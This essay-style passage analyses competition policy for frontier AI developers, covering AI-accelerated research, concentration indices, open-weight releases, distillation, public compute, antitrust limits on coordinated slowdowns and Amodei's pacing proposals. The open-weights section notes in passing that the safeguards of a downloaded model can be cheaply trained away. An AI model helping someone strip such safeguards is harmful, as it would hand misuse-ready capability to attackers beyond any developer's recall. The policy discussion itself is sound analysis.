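The newest force is AI that speeds up AI research. METR investigated this inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already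 has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

If only the leader gets this speed-up, its lead grows quickly. A developer that starts three months ahead and works twice as fast as its rival will be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. If both double their speed, the rival can do the three months of work that separated them in six weeks. So far the public evidence looks more like the second case, since the best open-weight model is still only about three months behind. But that figure covers only released models, and the leaders do much of their research with models they haven't released.

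Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 28% of the five largest American developers' total compute, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. These shares give an index of about 2,200. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

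This calculation uses shares of chips rather than sales, and it leaves out every other developer. Sales look more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone bring the index to nearly 2,800. In 2026 the leading Chinese firms' AI revenue was still small by comparison.

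### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies build products without paying to train their own model. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026), the licence lets anyone run, change and redistribute the model free of charge, even in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy.

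Amazon's open-weight model Ergo is free to copy but expensive to run. At one byte each, its 1.1 trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips. Most users will rent those chips from a cloud company. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt about how easy it will be to run elsewhere at first. Amazon can therefore give the model away and still profit from it. The release makes customers less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, though some may come to rely more on Amazon.

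Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open and closed models in its announcement. Mistral Large 4 comes from the French company Mistral, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 are Chinese.

| Model | Weights | Amazon's private coding tasks | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
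| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |

On DeepSWE, the two best open models beat both closed ones. But they trail the closed models by about 15 to 27 points on Amazon's private tasks, which Amazon kept out of the training of its open model, Ergo, and by more on scientific work. Amazon chose the private tasks from its own business, which could favour Ergo over other open models but hardly explains why the closed models did so much better. A government that relied on the DeepSWE scores would overestimate how competitive the industry is.

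The main drawback of open weights is that nobody can recall them. If OpenAI discovers that criminals are using one of its closed models to hack hospitals, it can close their accounts or withdraw the model. If criminals do the same with Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, Amazon can publish a safer version, but they can keep using the old one. They can also train away the safeguards, as Simon Lermen and colleagues did with Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model in 2023 for less than $200. An acceptable-use policy gives Amazon grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but does little to stop an anonymous gang.

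The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available before Ergo and does better on two of these three tests, so Ergo probably gives attackers little that they lacked. The first open model to reach a dangerous ability matters far more. A sensible policy would therefore test open models most carefully when they are about to surpass every earlier open model in hacking or biology. Defenders can also use a closed model to find and repair weaknesses in the months before an open model of similar ability is released.

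### Distillation

Developers can also catch up by distillation. A follower might send a leading model a million programming problems and train its own model on the solutions, so the leader in effect pays for part of the follower's research.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. In the same article, an American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one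 factor among several.

The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, so the dispute is about contracts as well as national rivalry. Distillation only partly explains Kimi K3.1 Pro's position, since a company that merely copied other models would find it hard to beat the models it copied on DeepSWE.

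Distillation keeps more developers near the frontier, but it weakens the incentive to spend money on being first. It can also spread abilities without the safety training that came with them. Because distilled models inherit mistakes from the originals, the extra developer adds less variety than it seems to. Leading developers can guard against distillation by checking customers' identities, limiting bulk use and hiding their models' reasoning, but these measures also hinder honest start-ups and outside researchers who need thousands of answers to test a model.

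### Public compute and public models

Governments can lend researchers and small companies computing power they can't afford. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024, gives academics access to government supercomputers and to chips and software donated by companies. In 2023 an official task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 24 days.

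In a related project, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million in August 2025, about half each, to a team led by the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit. The team is building open models for scientists over five years, and it publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. Amazon didn't release Ergo's training data, so a researcher who wants to know whether particular documents caused a fault can learn more from the Allen Institute's models. But Anthropic spends $152 million in about 34 hours, and each of the most expensive training runs costs more than that.

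European plans are much larger. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip did the work of two or three H100s, the five together would equal 1.0 to 1.5 million H100s, roughly Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. Anthropic will have many more by the time the gigafactories open, and the gigafactories will divide their chips among many companies and universities.

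These programmes are too small to create another frontier developer. To match Anthropic alone, a government would have to spend about $40 billion a year on compute. Smaller sums can still train people whom new developers could hire, pay for research that doesn't depend on a company's permission, and support technical approaches that investors ignore.

Public compute also creates a political problem, because officials have to decide who gets it and may favour well-known universities or companies with good lobbyists. Nvidia's contribution to the Allen Institute's project encourages scientists to build their software around Nvidia's chips, which makes it harder for rival chipmakers to enter the market.

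### Buying from several suppliers

A large customer can support several developers by dividing its orders among them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If one company failed or refused a job, the Pentagon would already have contracts with the others.

The Pentagon had contracts with four suppliers, but when it had to replace Claude, it found that not every military system had four suppliers. A buyer that wants to be able to switch quickly has to test a second model on each important system and keep it ready.

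Whether a reserve AI supplier is worthwhile depends on what an interruption would cost. Suppose a ministry has a 10% chance each year of losing its AI supplier, which would cost it $500 million. A reserve that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to $50 million a year. The ministry would have to pay for security checks and staff training twice, and a reserve model that failed on the same inputs as the first would be worth less. For a minor office system, the reserve would probably cost more than it saved.

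Splitting orders among developers makes a buyer less dependent on any one of them, but it does little to keep those developers in business, because a $200 million contract is tiny beside a frontier developer's costs. Governments have more influence through the terms they set. If they require systems to work with any supplier's model, other customers may adopt the same standard, which would make switching easier for everyone. Easier switching also weakens the pressure to race, so this is one of the few measures that could help both competition and safety.

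### Merger control and antitrust enforcement

Competition law can stop developers from buying each other. A merger raises the concentration index by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares. A merger of Meta and SpaceXAI, the two smallest of the five by compute, would raise it by about 330. Under the 2023 guidelines, American agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market. The agencies would measure shares by sales instead of chips, but on these figures even a merger of the smaller developers would face a serious challenge.

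A company can get much of what a merger offers without buying the other company. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Inflection survived but stopped competing at the frontier. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and then cleared it. A regulator that reviews only share purchases would miss deals like this.

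Courts can also limit the advantage of having more users. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, Judge Amit Mehta barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to share some data about users' searches with qualified competitors, which gives them part of the feedback that only Google had. Sharing this data risks users' privacy, because a search history can identify a person even without a name attached.

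Antitrust cases move slowly compared with AI development. The American government sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and the court didn't decide the remedy until almost five years after the suit began. Strict merger control can also discourage new companies, since many investors in start-ups expect to get their money back by selling to a larger firm. And enforcement preserves careless developers as well as careful ones. A developer that can't afford good security might be less likely to have its model stolen if a stronger rival bought it.

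### Projects by middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China can support their own developers. In August 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams to build national AI models and promised them chips and data. In January 2026 it dropped two, one of them partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Using the component was a sensible way to save money, so the decision was harsh on that team. But it fitted the programme's purpose, because a national model that depends on a foreign one gives the country less protection if the foreign supplier changes its terms.

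Mistral is the best-known European attempt. It is a private company, and its largest shareholder since 2025 has been ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Mistral's Large 4 model scored less than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private tasks. A European government could use the model for translation or routine programming without depending on an American company, but not yet for the most difficult work.

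Middle powers could get closer to the frontier by pooling their money. Ten countries each paying $4 billion a year could match Anthropic's compute bill. But they would have to agree on where to put the data centres and who would control the model, and together they would add only one developer.

Such a project would probably still need American chips. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies whose members share chips freely and deny them to adversaries. Membership would help a middle power build its own systems, though the country that supplies most of the chips would have great influence over the other members.

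An extra developer adds to the pressure to race only if it might win. A national project two years behind the leaders gives them little reason to hurry and does little to limit their power. If it caught up, it would bring both the benefits and the dangers of another frontier rival.

### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Competition law keeps AI developers separate, but it can also stop them from agreeing to be careful. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to wait six months before training their next models. The delay might prevent a disaster, but it would also spare all three the cost of keeping up with each other and let them charge current prices for longer. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could easily see this as one.

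A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry can't exempt itself because it thinks competition is unsafe.

Agreements among AI companies to delay "capabilities" might also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would have protected the public by reducing air pollution. The carmakers settled the case without admitting to the agreement.

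In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao answered that the industry's call for an antitrust exemption is a ruse and that developers can hold safety talks without one.

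Developers can do a good deal under existing law. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused training. They can publish safety research, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law that limits them all, because the Constitution protects their right to petition the government. Courts tend to accept technical standards that are open to every company and don't control prices or output. But it is legally much riskier for a company to promise to stop if its rivals do, though such a promise would do the most to end a race.

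A narrow exemption tries to permit this without permitting a cartel. It would have to settle in advance:

- which subjects the companies may discuss, such as test results, accidents and the conditions for a pause, with prices, customers and wages excluded;
- which officials attend the meetings and keep a record;
- how smaller developers can take part, so that the largest don't write standards that only they can meet;
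- when the exemption expires.

The Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic. A similar agreement for AI could start sooner than a new law, but it would cover only companies that chose to join and would depend on the president's support.

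Any exemption lets companies learn more from the meetings than they need for safety. If Anthropic knows that OpenAI won't release a model before June, it has less reason to cut its prices in April. A law that imposes the same limit on every developer avoids much of this problem, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything with each other.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) asks for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He rejects a general pause as neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His outline has five principles, and Parekh (2026) explains the details in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The last column below is an estimate of who would lose most.

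| Principle | What it would require | Who would find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Smaller developers, because much of the work is the same for everyone |
| Testing and auditing | Let an agency or licensed testers examine models; the government could block a release or a training run | Smaller developers, and any developer the government disliked |
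| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Developers with few staff to deal with them |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next | The leader |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Developers with the most capable models |

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the compute that developers use for capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they let a developer move faster by making its models safer.

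David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. His reason was that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also said the rules wouldn't work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own purposes.

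Fixed regulatory costs weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones. Suppose the required tests, paperwork and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million a year. Such rules can reduce the number of competitors even if nobody intended them to.

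The argument is much weaker for the speed limit and the capability thresholds, because they restrict the leading developer most. The speed limit would even counteract one of the forces that concentrate the industry. If the leader has to wait before using its newest model for research, its models add less to its lead.

Some of the plan's critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but not his dislike of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's September essay by objecting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Karpf thinks examiners inside banks are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by giving the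 government power to block models.

Other critics think the plan asks too little of the companies. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the speed limit into the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down would gain a year or two, though he also proposes other limits.

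Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which in the same model delays superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's first article on the plan. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, which fits both complaints, but one morning's share price is weak evidence for either.

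### Liability, state laws and secret rules

In September, Sacks proposed disciplining developers through product liability instead of a system of approvals, and said they were free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union's stricter product liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026.

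Liability helps small developers because they pay nothing in advance for harm they never cause. It works badly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, which is a bigger problem with small companies. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and would let an injured person sue a developer even if it had obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

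Amodei and Mowshowitz also want states to be free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does. This prevents a weak national law from limiting safety rules everywhere. But a developer may then have to follow several sets of rules at once, which is another fixed cost. The policy is better for safety, but it could be worse for small companies unless the states exempt them.

The power to block training could reduce competition far more than the cost of paperwork. Parekh compares this power to a licence to train. An official who could refuse that licence could decide which developers survive, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that the government may punish a company it disagrees with. Safeguards against misuse of this power matter more to plural development than the price of an audit. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, and his earlier proposal called for protection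 against political favouritism.

In August 2026 the White House and the largest companies agreed on a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers objected because the government hadn't published the framework. A company that helped negotiate a test can prepare for it, while a new competitor can't read the requirements. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing, without explicit authority from Congress. A published law could therefore be fairer to small developers than informal supervision, even if it cost them more to follow.

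### Exempting small developers

Size thresholds are the usual answer to the capture objection. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing only for models above a certain amount of training compute. SB 27, a bill Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would also set a minimum for company spending. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

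Exempting developers below a spending threshold limits the share of any developer's research budget that goes to compliance. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer just above a $1 billion threshold spends 5% of its research budget on it. A start-up with a $100 million budget, which would otherwise have spent half of it on compliance, is exempt.

The bill would limit the share of compute that covered developers use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research, though they could sell the model to customers in the meantime. If the seller's terms allowed, a small developer could then use the model for its own research sooner than the company that built it, which would help the small developer catch up.

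Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay small. A company that has spent $990 million might delay an experiment until the next year or split its work with a partner. This is tolerable if the threshold is high enough that few companies are near it.

A more serious difficulty is that compute becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so a model of that size would cross the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 30 trillion tokens. Amazon estimates that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as compute-efficient on code as the base model of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025. With the same gain, a programming ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold.

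According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a fair answer, but it is also an argument against size thresholds, because a company with a few million dollars could train Ergo further for hacking and stay far below the bill's $1 billion threshold.

Legislators could reduce the problem by setting different thresholds for different duties. Embedded evaluators and limits on research speed could apply only to developers that spend billions. A short test of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons could apply to any model that seemed likely to outperform the best ones already available, whoever made it. If the government paid for that test, a small developer would lose some time but little money.
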